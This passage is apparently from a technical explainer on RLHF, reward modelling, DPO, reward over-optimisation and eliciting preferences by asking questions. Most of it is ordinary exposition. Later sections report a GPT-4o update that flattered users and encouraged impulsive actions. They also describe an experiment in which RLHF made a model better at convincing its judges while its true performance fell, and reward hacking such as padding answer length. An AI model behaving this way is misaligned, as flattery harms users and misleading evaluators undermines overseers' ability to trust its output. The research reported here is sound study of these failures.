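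Most early systems used the algorithm PPO for this stage. It samples an answer, scores it, subtracts the penalty and compares the result with the one another network predicted. PPO then makes the answer's tokens more probable if the result was better than predicted and less probable if it was worse. It also limits how far each update can move the policy.

The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since pushing the score too far leads to over-optimisation. It also keeps the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, the penalty was part of the task itself, because raters judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

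Training can also damage abilities that raters don't test. InstructGPT became somewhat less accurate on standard tests of reading and translation, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on pre-training text, which greatly reduced the drop in accuracy.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

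λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy scores as well as π*.

The earlier argument that RLHF is a form of imitation used this policy with λ = 1. In general, 1/λ takes the place of the rationality coefficient in Luce's rule. Zeng and colleagues point out that the same formula describes a person who maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default.

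For example, suppose a customer asks what to do about a cancelled flight. One answer explains how to claim a refund, and the other only apologises. If 73 percent of raters prefer the first, the difference in reward is the log-odds:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If the reference model gives both answers with equal probability, the best policy is exp(1/λ) times as likely to give the first answer as the second. With λ = 1, considering only these two answers, it gives the first 73 percent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With λ = 0.1, the first answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the second, so the 27 percent of raters who preferred the apology have almost no effect on what customers see.

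The best policy also depends on the reference model. If that model were 100 times as likely to apologise as to explain the refund, the best policy with λ = 1 would still apologise 97 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the best policy would explain the refund about 200 times as often as it apologised.

Developers rarely ask a hundred people about the same two answers. The reward model is usually trained on one verdict per pair, so it must estimate the 73 percent from similar cases. Bai and colleagues tested such estimates by checking whether score gaps predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scoring answer in new comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness data came very close to the logistic curve, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

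### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can't compute Z(x), so the pipeline uses reinforcement learning instead of applying the formula directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

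The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( λ log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − λ log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) )

This gives the probability of the raters' choices in terms of the policy, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with the language model and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is −log of this probability, averaged over the data. DPO needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers during training.

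In the refund example, the two answers start with equal probability, so the formula predicts an even split among raters. Each rater who prefers the refund answer pushes its probability up and the apology's down, and each rater who disagrees does the opposite. The strength of a push is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite preference. Once the model predicts that 73 percent prefer the refund answer, 73 pushes of strength 0.27 toward it balance 27 pushes of strength 0.73 away from it, so the average change is zero. With λ = 0.1, this happens when the refund answer is 21,000 times as likely as the apology, just as in the full pipeline.

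Choices can't determine the zero point of a reward function, but RLHF doesn't require it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

One-sided records are a bigger problem. If every rater prefers the refund answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of the apology approaches zero, whatever the value of λ. A separate reward model has the same weakness, but developers often train it for only one pass through the data, so its scores stay moderate and λ still restrains the policy.

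In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summaries and short dialogues. Lambert recalls that no influential model was trained with DPO for several months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. It then became popular with groups that publish their models, because it is much simpler to run. But he reports that reinforcement learning still prevails in leading models, although he finds its advantage hard to quantify.

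### How developers collect comparisons

People can compare two summaries faster than they can write one. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimated that reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. When people made three comparisons after each reading, each comparison took 2.3 minutes, including its share of the reading time, while a written summary took 6.5. However, a comparison supplies less than one bit of information, while a written summary could supply thousands.

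Ranking several answers at once produces more comparisons from the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank 4 to 9 answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each answer appears in several pairs, so treating the pairs as independent data made the reward model overfit. The researchers fixed this by training on all the pairs for a prompt together.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the model, choosing one of two replies at each turn and continuing from it. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers could also say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The reward model therefore had to estimate how strong each preference was from how consistently people chose, as the choice models for the traveller's flights did.

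Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a similar one. A reward model trained only on an early version's answers may score a later version's answers inaccurately. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, raters preferred the model trained with continually updated comparisons 71 percent of the time over one trained only with comparisons collected at the start. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week for the same reason.

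Fresh preference data are expensive. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract with a specialist supplier that costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and supplier first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer may discard much of that data. Companies also collect comparisons from their own users, for instance by occasionally showing them two chatbot replies and asking which is better.

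Developers can create some comparisons without a rater. If a maths problem has a known solution, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. A developer can also generate one poem with an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and one without it, then label the first as the winner.

These language-model projects mostly compared whatever answers their models produced. Unlike the elicitation systems described earlier, they did not choose pairs by the expected value of information. Christiano and colleagues had called this the ideal basis for choosing questions but left it to future work.

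### RLHF in late 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its main training on text. Lambert's book divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, software checks the result, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a final answer with the correct one.

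Tülu 3, a model whose developers published their full recipe in 2024, used all three. They fine-tuned it on about a million examples, trained it on about a million preference pairs and then ran RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, relied much more on RLVR. DeepSeek used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage, alongside further training on problems with checkable answers.

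For several 2026 models, developers trained specialist teacher models and then used them to train a single student. Lambert reports that Kimi K3's developers trained nine teachers for different skills, and that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. The student writes its own answers, and the relevant teacher supplies a target probability for every token. Because these targets apply to the student's own answers, it can learn to recover from its mistakes, which ordinary cloning doesn't teach. If a teacher has learned from human comparisons, those comparisons indirectly influence the student.

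Reinforcement learning has also become much larger. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 to 7 percent. Human feedback has not necessarily grown at the same rate, because the large runs train agents across about a million environments, far more than people could judge by hand.

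Other models now make many of the judgements that remain. In AI feedback, a language model compares two answers in place of a human rater. With a rubric, the model scores an answer against weighted criteria written for that prompt, often by another model. The table shows how each kind of feedback could apply to the flight assistant.

| Kind of feedback | Source of the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
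| Human comparisons | A model fitted to raters' choices | Raters prefer the reply that explains both flights |
| AI feedback | A language model's choices, or a reward model fitted to them | The judge prefers the same reply |
| Rubric | A language model's marks | 3 points for stating the full price, 5 for mentioning a tight connection |
| Verifiable reward | An automatic check | The ticket has the right date and name |

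Lambert finds that AI-written answers have largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning, but that the evidence is mixed on whether AI has done the same for comparisons. Academic studies have found that AI judgements work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. These companies don't publish what share of their comparisons comes from humans, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human raters.

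Automatic checks can't always replace human preferences. Software can confirm that the assistant booked a ticket for the right day and stayed within a $400 limit, but not whether saving four hours is worth $180 to this traveller. Paid raters comparing the options can't tell either, unless they know how much she values her time.

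## Is an RLHF reward model a model of human utility?

A rater who prefers the refund answer to the apology gives the same kind of evidence as a traveller who prefers flight B to flight A, and developers can fit both choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. This makes it natural to think of the reward model as a utility function for text. The table compares typical uses of RLHF and the two older ways of learning what people want.

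| | Utility elicitation | Inverse reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Outcomes, such as a flight at a certain price | States and actions in a task | Texts, each as an answer to a prompt |
| Whose judgement counts | The person the decision is for | The person who acted, often an expert | Many paid raters or users, pooled |
| Where the choices come from | The system picks questions that could improve the decision | Whatever situations the person met | Usually pairs of answers the model happened to write |
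| Uncertainty | A range or distribution of possible utilities | One reward, or a distribution in Bayesian versions | Usually one fitted network |
| When the system uses the model | At each decision | While planning or training, perhaps in a new environment | During training, after which the policy runs without it |
| Limit on maximising it | None, once the system has asked enough | Usually none | A KL penalty |

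Most cells in the table have exceptions. In the heart transplant study, the researchers averaged 26 people's weights and trained a policy on the result. Some developers keep the reward model after training and use it to pick the best of several answers (best-of-N sampling).

The last row follows partly from the row on uncertainty. An elicitation system that tracks its uncertainty can use it to decide when to stop asking questions and choose the best option. A standard reward model outputs a single score with no measure of its reliability, so developers limit how far training optimizes that score.

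### Two readings of the reward model

The argument for describing reward modelling as utility learning is statistical. Engineers sometimes tune a design, such as a car's suspension, by asking a driver which of two settings feels better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compares one such method, preferential Bayesian optimisation, with RLHF. This method gives each setting a hidden utility and uses Thurstone's model for the choices. RLHF also uses hidden utilities, but it computes them with a neural network and replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one.

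The older method tracks its uncertainty, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. In one of Cercola and colleagues' tests, with ten quantities to adjust, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. RLHF can handle hundreds of thousands of comparisons between texts. Its scores can also predict new choices well, as Anthropic's early helpfulness models did. An economist who regards a utility function as a summary of choices could reasonably consider that sufficient.

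Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue against treating a reward model as a model of human utility. They prefer the name "reward model" because developers use it as a training target, and they doubt that it represents human values accurately. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems with a clear definition of success, such as using the least energy, and nobody can define the best possible conversation in that way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers one person with consistent preferences, whereas RLHF pools many raters. In early projects, people and reward models agreed on only about 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, and we can't tell from the pooled figure how much of the remainder was carelessness rather than real disagreement. A reward model is also built from a language model, so it may contain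 preferences that no rater expressed.

Some of this would count against McFadden's forecasts too, since he pooled data from different commuters. It matters more that developers judge a reward model "good when it is good for the downstream task", as Lambert and colleagues put it, without asking whether it describes anybody correctly.

If the reward model's score measures human utility, a higher score should mean a better answer for any answer the policy comes to produce during training, and a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy. Neither has to be true if the score is only a training signal.

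### Scores from different prompts

As we saw with DPO, adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy. The constant can differ between prompts, so we can't compare scores across prompts.

Suppose the refund answer scores 2 and the apology scores 1, while two haikus written for a different prompt score 7 and 3. The weaker haiku isn't necessarily more useful than the refund answer, because subtracting 10 from both haiku scores would fit the raters' choices equally well. An airline that searched its chat logs for low scores would therefore not necessarily find the customers it had served badly. It could still compare two chatbots on the same prompts, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels when one chatbot's score is subtracted from the other's.

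The traveller's utility function also has an arbitrary zero, but the same zero applies to every flight, so the assistant can compare a trip to Cardiff with a trip to Bangkok. An RLHF reward model has a separate zero for every prompt. Raters could make rewards comparable across prompts by saying whether they would rather have the better haiku or the better refund answer, but the standard pipeline doesn't collect such comparisons.

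The gap between two answers doesn't depend on the constant, but it measures how consistently raters chose, not how much the choice matters. The 4-point gap between the haiku means that 98 percent of raters would pick the better one, perhaps because the other has the wrong number of syllables. The 1-point gap between the refund answer and the apology means that only 73 percent would pick the refund answer, even though a customer who never learns how to claim a refund loses far more than the reader of a bad haiku. Lambert and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask whether training should treat instructions about healthcare like choices of food.

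Some gaps between reward scores do have a correct size relative to each other. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap between either one and a wrong answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 102 questions of this kind. The model with the best overall result scored 81 out of 100 on them.

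### Judging a result or judging a decision

The standard formula for predicting which of two clips of behaviour a person will prefer adds up the reward for each step and compares the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think people judge differently. In a game where the player loses one point per step until reaching a goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2. The formula therefore predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer the first clip.

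Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

V* is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position onward. If both clips start five steps from the goal, V*(start) is −5. The clip that moves closer ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The other ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The probability of preferring the clip that moves closer is then σ(4 − 0), or 98 percent.

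Whether people judge clips by total reward or by regret affects what we can learn from their comparisons. Suppose each step toward a goal costs one point, and we add two points to the reward for every step. The totals of equally long clips all rise by the same amount, so people who judge by totals make the same choices. But each step now earns a point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. People who judge by regret make different choices, because a clip that ends at the goal now looks like a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward with the right optimal policies if people judge by regret, but may not be if they judge by totals.

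They then tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

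On choices not used for fitting, the regret model gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for the summed-reward model and 50 percent for guessing. Rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often when there were about 90 preferences or fewer, while both models always achieved it with 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. People therefore seem to consider more than the total reward, at least in this game. However, the players knew the exact reward or penalty for each move, and raters of chatbot answers don't have that information.

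Most developers fit summed reward anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people in fact judge by regret, the fitted function estimates the advantage function, measured against the best possible behaviour (COACH measured it against the learner's current behaviour). The best action in each state scores zero and the others score less. The score already accounts for what comes next, so a system can simply take the highest-scoring action.

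Using an exact advantage function as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Using an estimated one is riskier, because errors can give a loop of actions a total reward slightly above zero, and a policy that maximises total reward will then repeat that loop forever. The tests behind these findings used simulated preferences in small grid worlds.

When a model gives one answer to one prompt, the answer's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best possible answer. That second amount is the same for every answer to the prompt, so comparing answers can't show whether a reward model has learned reward or advantage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that one can derive the standard method for language models from either interpretation.

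Whether the score measures immediate reward or advantage matters more in a conversation. Suppose the assistant asks a traveller, "Is price or time more important to you?" The question doesn't help the traveller yet, but it may lead to a better booking. Developers have usually trained chatbots as if each reply were the last. If the score measures immediate reward, this training ignores the rest of the conversation, and Knox and colleagues find no justification for it. If raters already consider where a reply will lead, the score is an advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct, even though the code is the same.

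However, an advantage function would be a poor substitute for a utility function. Asking the traveller about price and time is a good decision if she can answer before the fare expires and a bad one if she can't, even though she wants the same things in both cases. The main argument for learning rewards was that they transfer to new conditions, and an advantage function loses that benefit because it scores decisions.

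### Pushing the score too far

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it mistakenly scores some answers too high, and reinforcement learning then favours those answers. Researchers usually study this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labels comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels, and the researchers then optimise the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

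In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence of the trained policy from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gain peaks when log d equals α/β − 1. If the formula continues to hold beyond the peak, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches about 2.7 times its peak value, or equivalently when KL reaches about 7 times its value at the peak.

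Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study gave no clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

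√(the smaller of log M and K)

Training beyond a KL divergence of K = log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more data doesn't help either unless training also increases. Even then, the benefit grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, and each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

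Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule over that same range. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gold score reached. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

The theory behind the rule assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models use neural networks because these generalise from one answer to similar ones. The experiments did not rely on this assumption, but they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and no people took part.

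Maximising an uncertain estimate does not have to lead to worse results. In one proof, Aouad and colleagues score each answer by its average gold reward, given all the comparisons and a correct prior. For any policy based on those comparisons, the expected gold reward equals the expected score, so a policy with a higher expected score also has a higher expected gold reward. The prenatal testing system picked strategies this way, averaging over the utilities a patient might have. An ordinary reward model is a single best-fitting function and does not lower high scores that rest on little evidence.

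### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

In the main part of *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must find the one good answer among four. Malik and colleagues checked whether success at this predicts success in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, all written by the same language model, to each question in seven standard tests. The models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

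Then they used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, and most of the relationship disappeared. The language model averaged 54.1 points on a set of tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the DPO level. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, because their developers had built them on a different family of language models from the one being trained.

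Other teams report similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better results in conversation tests, while a larger reward model did. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

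*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the policy already gives fairly often, so the effect of a scoring error depends on the policy. An error on an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect. Misranking two bad answers is also usually harmless if both score below the policy's average.

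Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best reply to the customer with the cancelled flight files the refund claim for them and deserves a score of 1. Explaining how to claim deserves 0.8, and everything else deserves −1. If the policy often explains but almost never files, accurate scores make it explain more and file even less, and training can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the explanation −1, the policy learns to file claims without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy.

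They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An adjusted measure of accuracy, which ignores mistakes among answers that score below the policy's average, usually predicted improvement better, but still weakly. These experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, although the researchers saw similar trends with a GPT model as judge.

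The helpful error is hard to reconcile with the view that a reward model represents human utility. With an ideal training algorithm, the true utility function would be the best reward, but with the algorithms developers use, an inaccurate one can work better. However, the correlation of 0.87 shows that reward models are good at choosing among answers a policy already gives. A reward model can work like a utility function for choosing answers but still be unreliable for changing the policy.

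### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses how to weight them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy,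 and OpenAI released the update.

This is the company's own early assessment. It gives no measurements, and the changes to memory and training data make it impossible to say how much the buttons contributed. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This case differs from the experiments with gold models, in which the proxy mispredicts the judge. OpenAI may well have measured users' approval correctly, but it wrongly treated approval in the moment as a sign that the answer was good for them. A perfectly accurate model of thumbs-up clicks would have had the same fault. The weights also fit the training-signal reading, since OpenAI chose them for the behaviour they produce and did not derive them from anyone's trade-offs.

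Paid raters can be misled as well. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made a model better at convincing its human judges. The judges' ratings of its performance rose by 9.4 points, while its true score fell by 1.8.

### Putting the uncertainty back

Several remedies restore something that RLHF dropped from the older methods, such as estimates of uncertainty. Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. One answer resembles many that raters have compared, and the reward model scores it 2, with a typical error of 0.5. Another is unlike anything in the data and scores 3, with a typical error of 2. If quality and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate of quality is 1.6 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second. A standard reward model would rank the second answer higher, but a system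 that accounted for the errors would rank the first higher.

Developers can estimate such errors with an ensemble of reward models, marking down answers on which the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

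Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model and use it to choose which answers to compare. After fitting the network, they treat the roughly 512 weights in its last layer as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on the fitted values. The distribution is wider wherever the data say less. For each prompt, the system then works as follows:

1. The policy writes several candidate answers.
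2. The system draws one plausible set of weights at random and takes the answer that scores highest under it.
3. It picks a rival for that answer, favouring strong candidates, candidates for which the probability of winning is most uncertain, or a mixture of the two.
4. A judge compares the pair, and the system refits the reward model after every 200 comparisons.

Like information gain, the measure of uncertainty in step 3 gives no weight to pairs that the system has already learned are evenly matched. It differs from the value of information because it doesn't account for whether the answer could change what the policy does.

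With 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1 percent for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent, from one run each. Every mixture of strong and uncertain rivals beat random pairs, but the random baseline got worse with more data, so the second gap is probably partly due to chance. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and the choices came from another reward model.

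Cercola and colleagues did not measure whether the trained policy improved. A few points of accuracy don't establish that it would, because accuracy and policy quality are only loosely connected.

Better uncertainty estimates would not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. They show where a reward model may be wrong about people's choices, but the users who tried the new model apparently did choose it. To find the fault, OpenAI would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as what those users said some weeks later about whether the advice had helped them.

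## Can language models elicit preferences by asking questions?

The flight assistant would avoid some of its mistakes if it asked the traveller what an hour is worth to her and whether anything rules out flight B. Unlike older elicitation systems, a language model can ask such questions in plain words and understand a rambling answer, but the usual training does little to encourage this.

### Why chatbots guess

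Developers have usually trained chatbots as if each reply were the last, so a reply that recommends a flight can look more useful to a rater than one that asks whether the traveller would pay $50 to save an hour. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that raters may prefer an attempted answer over a question, even when the answer is wrong. Raters also rarely see a conversation in which a question led to a better answer. They don't know what the person behind a vague request wanted, so the chatbot learns to give what raters guess a typical user would want.

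One remedy is to judge a question only after the user has answered it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) has a simulated user answer the chatbot's question, then compares the final answer with the one given directly. Ties go to the direct answer, so the chatbot doesn't learn to ask needlessly. For a traveller with a v of 30, the question would win, because flight B, the direct recommendation, is $60 worse for her than A. A traveller with a v of 80 would get B either way, so the direct recommendation would win the tie.

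Telling a chatbot to ask users what they want does not guarantee better answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of leading models in which 29 percent of attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user worse than a generic one.

### What a question costs

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give a simple formula for when a question is worth asking. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about a result. The system asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. The user's utility is

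U = n − k − B

A question therefore carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Learning one preference directly can prevent at most one wrong guess, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer also improves guesses about other preferences.

Suppose a system has to guess ten of a traveller's preferences about a trip, and its utility is the number it gets right minus one point for each question it asks. Half of travellers favour comfort and half favour economy, but each person differs from their group on about one preference in ten. If the system asks nothing, it gets five preferences wrong on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question and assumes the other preferences follow the same pattern, it gets 1.6 wrong on average, and utility rises to 7.4. A second question reduces the errors only to 1.4, so utility falls to 6.6.

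Now suppose nine in ten travellers favour comfort. The average utility is 8.2 if the system assumes that everyone does, and still 7.4 if it asks one question. A system that maximises the average should therefore ask nothing. But the comfort group then gets 9 and the economy group gets 1, whereas one question would give both groups 7.4.

Park and colleagues find that a system designed to take inequality into account may need to ask more questions, although in their model an extreme concern for the worst-off can make it best to ask nothing. They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, trying to predict each person's two favorites. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the highest average utility. Placing more weight on inequality raised the best number to nine, and then to all ten. However, the 0.3 is an assumption, and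 the model treats questions as equally burdensome for everyone, whether they are planning a honeymoon or standing in an airport queue.

### Letting the model run the conversation

In the simplest design, the language model both asks the questions and predicts the person's preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and a short description of the topic, and told it to write the most informative next question. After the interview, GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. The system had no utility function and needed no further training.

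The researchers tried three topics: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of topic and method. Each spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling existing articles, or writing a description of their preferences, then judged test cases.

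Interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three topics, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the invented examples. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions on every topic, but the bread study was too small to establish that difference. On a seven-point scale of mental demand, people generally rated interviews no harder than writing a description, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

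People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. For articles, they rated the coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer would have found this exception by asking about the .edu address.

GATE doesn't explicitly track what is still uncertain, so the language model has to judge whether a topic needs another question, and it can judge badly. In an example from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), GPT-3.5 kept asking about the first thing a user liked until it repeated a question word for word. More recent models still uncovered at most 54 percent of the user's preferences in the simulated shopping conversations of *Beyond expert users* (2026), partly because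 many of their questions only confirmed what the user had already said.

### Letting a utility model choose the questions

The second design uses the language model only to handle words. A separate utility model records what the answers imply and picks the next question. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built such a system, called OPEN. For the flight assistant, one round would go like this:

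1. The language model lists features that may matter to a traveller, here price and travel time, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The utility model creates a set of imaginary travellers, or "personas", with different weights on those features. Say there are four, with v at 20, 40, 60 and 80, all equally likely, and β at 0.02.
3. The utility model scores possible comparisons by information gain. Comparing A with B would yield 0.34 bits. Comparing two flights where one is ten hours faster and $500 dearer would yield 0.72 bits, so it picks that pair.
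4. The language model turns the pair into a question: "Would you pay $500 more to arrive ten hours sooner?"
5. The traveller says yes. The utility model reweights the personas by how likely each was to say yes.
6. The utility model fits a normal curve to the reweighted personas, draws new ones from it and returns to step 3.

The table shows step 5.

| Persona's v | Probability before | Chance of saying yes | Probability after |
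|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $40 | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| $60 | 25% | 88% | 44% |
| $80 | 25% | 99.8% | 50% |

The average v rises from $50 to $69, and its standard deviation falls from $22 to $12. Without drawing new personas, the system could only choose among the original four.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles, using ten features such as whether an article discusses science. About 40 people per method answered questions for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN's utility model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. OPEN's comparisons were also more useful to the utility model than comparisons written by GPT-4 alone.

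But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. People evidently revealed things in their own words that a choice between two options didn't capture. OPEN's utility model couldn't use those answers because it accepted only a choice of A or B.

### Turning free text into evidence

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to learn from what people write as well as from their comparisons. A language model scores how strongly a sentence bears on each dimension of the person's utility function, and in which direction. For example, "I love volatility" counts as evidence of a high tolerance for risk. The system uses these scores to make a limited update to the same probabilities that it updates after a comparison. It can also add a dimension during a conversation.

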